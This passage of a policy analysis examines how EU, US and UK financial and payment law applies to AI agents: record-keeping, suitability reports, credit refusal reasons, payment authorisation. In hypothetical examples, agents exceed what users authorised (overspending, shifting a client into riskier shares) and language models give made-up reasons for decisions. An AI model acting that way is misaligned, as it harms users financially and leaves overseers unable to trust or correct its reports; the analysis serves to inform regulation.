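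That case also shows how slow enforcement under existing law can be. Australia's consumer regulator sued Trivago in 2018, and the penalty came almost four years later, after experts had examined the ranking algorithm. If an agent's maker has replaced the model and deleted the saved pages, a regulator may have nothing to examine. According to Digital Watch, the UK relies mostly on enforcement after harm has occurred, which may be too slow if flawed agents spread widely, the near-term scenario that most worries the UK regulators.

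Much of this disagreement disappears when the proposed duties are specific. Existing law prohibits the worst conduct, such as hiding a commission that would affect the buyer's choice, but doesn't clearly require companies to keep the evidence. Requiring them to save the agent's log and the pages it relied on for as long as a user could reasonably complain would help enforce the rules the CMA wants to rely on. It would also probably help the washing-machine buyer more than extending Article 15(1)(h) to every purchase, since a right to learn the logic behind a decision is of little use when the company can't reconstruct it.

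Agents that deal with the state may need separate rules. Loosemore argues that the norms for public services shouldn't simply follow those for shopping, because public services are universal and mistakes can have profound consequences. If an agent enters the wrong income on a benefits form, the claimant can't fix the error by asking for a refund, as a shopper might. As of mid-November, Loosemore knew of no senior figure in the UK government who had set out how the government will respond to agents that use public services for citizens.

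The UK may get a logging standard through data protection law before it passes a consumer statute. In October the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which will inform its guidance and the statutory code. Its 30 questions to developers and businesses covered tamper-evident logs and ways to identify individual agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). If the code recommends such logs, a company that keeps none would find it harder to persuade the ICO that it had taken its duties seriously.

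## Legal texts and supervisory statements: investing, credit and payments

Investment firms, lenders and banks already have to keep records of much of what the ICO is asking agent builders about. Finance has stricter rules partly because a client may not find out for years whether an investment suited them, and because the adviser may earn more from some products than others. Most of these firms also need a licence, so a regulator can inspect their files without waiting for a complaint.

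The explanation a firm has to give depends on the decision. An investment adviser has to justify its advice, and a lender has to state what caused a refusal. If a customer disputes a payment, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it.

### What a European adviser must put in writing

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires an adviser to find out about a client's knowledge, finances, objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses before recommending anything. The firm must give a retail client a suitability report before the trade. Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the details, requires the report to outline the advice and explain how it fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including how long they want to invest and how much they could afford to lose. If the advice is to sell one investment and buy another, the firm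 must also compare the costs and benefits of the switch and tell the client whether the benefits are greater.

A firm that manages the portfolio itself, as most robo-advisers do, must still assess suitability, but it uses periodic reports to explain how the portfolio fits the client.

A suitability report justifies a decision but need not describe how it was made. A firm could therefore write an accurate report for a suitable fund even if its model picked the fund only because it came first in a list.

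The record-keeping rules come closer to requiring the history. Under Article 72 of the same regulation, a regulator must be able to reconstruct each key stage of a transaction from the firm's records and see what an entry contained before any correction. Nobody should be able to alter the records in any other way, a problem that chained hashes address. Under the suitability guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a firm should also be able to establish afterwards why it gave a piece of advice, even if the client ignored it.

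ESMA applied these rules to AI in a public statement in May 2024. It expects firms to be open with clients about the part AI plays in investment decisions and to record the data sources and algorithms they use, along with any later changes. Management remains responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers employees' use of public chatbots such as ChatGPT, with or without their managers' knowledge.

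The statement is guidance, but the duties in MiFID II bind firms. Under Article 54, using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

### What US firms must do and keep

In the US, the rules depend on whether the firm is an investment adviser or a broker. An adviser has a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It must give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's aims, and disclose its conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

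A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must follow Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. The broker must disclose its fees and conflicts, understand the risks and costs of what it recommends, and have a reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in the customer's best interest.

Neither set of rules requires anything like the European suitability report. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, it encouraged brokers to write down their reasons for some recommendations, such as complex or risky ones, but did not require it. A US client may therefore get pages about fees and conflicts of interest but no written explanation of why the portfolio suits them.

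Rule 204-2 requires an adviser to keep a memorandum of each order that names who recommended the trade and who placed it. The adviser must also keep its written communications about recommendations, generally for five years. When brokers collect information from a retail customer or give information to one under Regulation Best Interest, they must keep it for at least six years.

These rules don't fit agents well, since there may be no person who recommended the trade. According to Charltons Quantum, Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, acknowledged in an early 2026 speech that the existing rules predate digital records, emphasizing the books-and-records rule. The law firm Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* describes advisers' obligations as unchanged "as yet".

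### Moving a client from 60% to 80% shares

Suppose a client has €200,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. She has told her adviser that she is comfortable with risk and that she will need most of the money for a house in three years. The adviser's agent recommends selling €40,000 of bonds and buying shares, which would put 80% of her money in shares.

If shares then fell by 40% and bonds held their value, she would lose €64,000 instead of €48,000. Her three-year deadline makes the advice doubtful, even though the switch might pass a simple test of costs and benefits. If each trade costs 0.25%, selling the bonds and buying the shares costs €200. If the adviser expects shares to return three percentage points a year more than bonds, the expected gain is €1,200 a year.

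In the EU, the adviser must tell her before the trade:

- what it recommends, and what the trade and the new funds will cost;
- how 80% in shares fits her three-year deadline, her attitude to risk and the loss she could bear;
- whether the benefits of switching exceed the costs;
- any conflict of interest that it can't adequately manage.

A US adviser must disclose its conflicts of interest and give advice in the client's best interest, but need not send her the second and third items in writing. Both firms should keep her profile, the recommendation, the messages about it and a record of the order for the examiner. The European firm must also keep the suitability report.

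| Duty | Chain of thought | Surrogate model | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the move suits her (EU) | No; it may be wrong or leave out the house | No; it describes how the model treats clients in general | No, but it shows which facts about her the agent read |
| Compare the switch's costs and benefits (EU) | Only if someone checks the sums | No | Partly; it can supply prices and fees |
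| Disclose conflicts (EU and US) | No | No, though it might expose a bias towards products that pay the firm | No |
| Record the order and who was responsible (US) | No | No | Yes, if the firm adds a responsible person |
| Let an examiner reconstruct the trade (EU) | Only as a supplement | No | Mostly, if it is complete and nobody can alter it unnoticed |
| Show that the firm supervises the model (EU and US) | Weak evidence | Useful evidence | Useful evidence |

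*An application of the rules above to this example. No regulator has published such a table.*

None of the three could serve as the suitability report. Ordinary software could first test the proposal against fixed limits, such as a maximum of 30% in shares for money a client needs within three years, and the adviser could then write the report from the client's profile. In this case the software would reject the move, whatever reasons the agent gave.

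The surrogate model would be most useful before the firm had any clients. Ross and Lo found that GPT-4o's decisions about shares depended mostly on self-reported risk tolerance. A firm that ran the same test on its own agent would learn that the agent might choose similar portfolios for a young client and one close to retirement if both reported a high risk tolerance.

### What regulators have published on agents

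Most of what financial regulators have published on AI agents is non-binding guidance. The SEC came closest to a binding rule in 2023, when it proposed one on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The SEC's clearest recent signal is its list of examination priorities for fiscal 2027. Examiners plan to check whether a product's liquidity, volatility, costs and time horizon fit the client's profile, and whether brokers consider reasonable alternatives, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. The move to 80% shares would fit the client's time horizon poorly. These lists reflect staff views, and the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) carries a disclaimer that it has no legal force and creates no new obligations.

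Daly went a little further in a January speech on how advisers vote their clients' shares. He argued that AI able to carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). The published text, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), notes that his remarks don't necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

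People cannot formally object to speeches or staff lists, which is a drawback of relying on them. In their history of robo-advisers and other tools, Gamba and colleagues credit the SEC's rulemaking with giving people a formal way to challenge decisions about what such tools may do.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees about 3,200 US brokerage firms, has been more specific. Its rules bind those firms, but its reports on AI mostly suggest ways to follow the rules. FINRA's *GenAI*, the AI chapter of its 2026 oversight report, warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. An auditor would need those details to rerun a decision.

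In January 2026 FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer listed trade execution among the jobs that firms were starting to explore for agents. His article, *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert), has a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December, sounded more cautious. It suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no agent access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). An agent at a firm that followed this advice could propose the move to 80% shares but couldn't make the trades.

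The UK's FCA set out its expectations in late November on a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some of these products may need authorisation at launch and others may come to need it as they develop. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator followed the page with examples of good and poor practice on 30 November and advised that agents need clear limits.

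The FCA's binding rules have not changed. The Consumer Duty already requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their areas. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that both will remain unchanged after the Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned report on AI in retail finance published in July. But the FCA will review which activities need its authorisation, which could matter more for general-purpose assistants.

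| Regulator | Binds firms | Only guides them |
|---|---|---|
| EU and ESMA | MiFID II and its delegated regulation | ESMA's 2024 statement on AI |
| SEC | Fiduciary duty, Regulation Best Interest, record-keeping rules | Examination priorities and staff speeches |
| FINRA | FINRA's own rules, including on supervision | Oversight reports and observations on agents |
| FCA | Consumer Duty, Senior Managers Regime, suitability rules | November 2026 page and examples of practice |

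Guidance still has some force in practice. Ignoring FINRA's suggestions does not in itself break a rule, but FINRA's binding Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. A broker that gave its agent full access to customers' accounts and kept no log would struggle to explain why its system was reasonable.

### An assistant connected to a brokerage account

All these duties assume that a regulated firm gives the advice. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent, such as Grok or the coding tool Cursor, to a separate account where the agent can choose investments and place orders (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood classes the account as self-directed (Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*), meaning that it treats the customer as making the investment decisions.

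That classification matters because Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. If the client with the house deposit connected her own assistant and it moved her to 80% shares, Robinhood would probably owe her no explanation of why the move suited her. It would have to confirm the trades and keep records of them, as it does for any other customer.

The company behind the assistant might owe her more if it counts as an investment adviser. US law defines an adviser broadly as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A monthly subscription could be compensation, and a portfolio built around her circumstances looks much more like advice than a newsletter does. But the company may not be in the business of giving such advice if it sells a general tool that also writes code and plans holidays. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026)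 treats the question as unresolved and quotes Robinhood's disclosures, under which users "assume all risk" for trades by AI agents.

Seven members of the House of Representatives put 13 questions about this to the SEC in June. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked whether connecting an outside agent reduces a broker's duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as an adviser. They also pointed to disclosures in which brokers declare that they don't supervise, monitor or audit these agents. They wanted answers by 31 July. A blogger looking for a public reply had found none by 13 August, according to elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*

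Robinhood does provide some protection. Customers review each trade before the agent places it unless they turn approvals off (Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*). Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that support staff can also compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. That comparison would help if she had told the agent to keep 60% in shares. If she had only told it to "grow my savings", the comparison would show that the agent did roughly as she asked, but nobody would have checked whether the portfolio suited her.

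The client may not notice this difference, because both agents might ask about her goals and give equally convincing reasons for their trades. An assistant connected to a brokerage account could at least state that no regulated adviser has assessed whether its trades suit the client.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law is unusual in requiring lenders to disclose what actually caused a decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low isn't enough.

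The official commentary requires lenders to give the actual reasons, even ones the applicant would find odd, and gives the age of a car as an example. A lender can't leave out a principal reason or substitute one that sounds more sensible. But the notice can be very brief. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

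The commentary also describes a way to find the reasons in a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. For an invented applicant, that might give:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 50 | 35 |
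| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Income | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 32 | 2 |

The principal reasons here are heavy use of existing cards and a short credit history. This is a simple form of feature attribution, and it is faithful because the points determine the decision. A language model that processes an application and outputs "refuse" doesn't produce such points. A lender could estimate each factor's influence with SHAP or by rerunning the model on altered applications, but would have to show that the estimates were accurate.

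The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed this problem in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it took the position that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when that wasn't the real one.

Neither circular bound lenders. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and promised to issue less guidance, so neither circular is now a dependable guide to what it will enforce. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position under the GDPR, requiring companies to explain the procedure they actually applied.

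If a lender cites "income" when refusing an applicant who earns $60,000, this can alert the applicant to a mistake by their form-filling agent. An insurer's reply about the data it used can reveal the same kind of mistake.

### What makes a payment authorised

Regulation E covers electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. If the consumer disputes a payment, the bank must prove it was authorised.

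An exception covers payments made by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or password. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those payments until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

If a consumer's agent holds their card details and spends $600 instead of $450, the consumer would probably lose a dispute with the bank under Regulation E. Software isn't a "person" as the regulation defines the word, so the bank could argue that the consumer made the payment with a tool. It could also argue that the consumer gave the details to the company running the agent, which then exceeded its authority. The consumer's position is stronger if a thief tricked the agent into handing over the details, because the regulation treats a payment as unauthorised when the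 person making it obtained the details through fraud.

Regulation E doesn't cover every payment an agent might make. Credit cards fall under a separate rule, Regulation Z. Regulation E also excludes payments whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so it wouldn't help the client whose agent moved her to 80% shares.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record that someone used the card or password is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The UK has kept much the same rules, while the EU plans to replace PSD2 with a new regulation.

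Most online payments in the EU also require two kinds of proof of identity, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint, with the check linked to a particular amount and payee. If the user approves €429 to a named shop this way, the bank has good evidence of consent. But an agent that holds the user's password and can read the codes the bank texts could pass the same check without the user, and the bank's records would look identical.

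The user could then truthfully say they had not consented to that payment. But PSD2 also requires customers to take reasonable steps to protect their credentials, and those who fail through gross negligence can bear the whole loss. Giving a password to a well-known agent is less reckless than giving it to a stranger, but a court might still not excuse it. Users are safer with an agent that never holds their password and either sends each payment to them for approval or works within a signed mandate.

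PSD2 also lets licensed companies start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request, but they must prove that their own part of the process worked properly. A company whose agent pays directly from users' bank accounts may need such a licence.

### Whether language models can meet these duties

Some in the industry object that these duties don't fit the technology. Wolk (2026), in *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties*, points out that the standards for advisers date from a time when human judgment drove every recommendation. A human adviser can at least be questioned about a decision, whereas a language model may give made-up reasons and a different answer when asked again. Ruppert concedes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. If the law requires true reasons, firms may have to keep their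 most capable models away from clients who can't afford a human adviser.

Regulators say the duty belongs to the firm, whatever tool it uses. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises FINRA's position as technology-neutral, with firms responsible for compliance when they use generative AI. Article 54 of the European regulation likewise makes the firm responsible for suitability.

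The reply is right about who is responsible, but it doesn't show that a firm can comply. I think a firm can comply for investment advice, because it can check whether holding 80% in shares suits a client without knowing what led the agent to suggest it. Human advisers also misremember and rationalise, and the law has never required a record of their thoughts.

The objection is much stronger for credit, where a good justification is no substitute for the actual reason. A lender could still use a language model to read bank statements and pass the figures to a conventional scoring system, which would make the decision and supply the reasons. The lender would lose information that the model might notice but the scoring system can't use, such as a letter explaining that last year's missed payments followed a hospital stay. An employee could read such letters, but would need to record how each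 one affected the decision.
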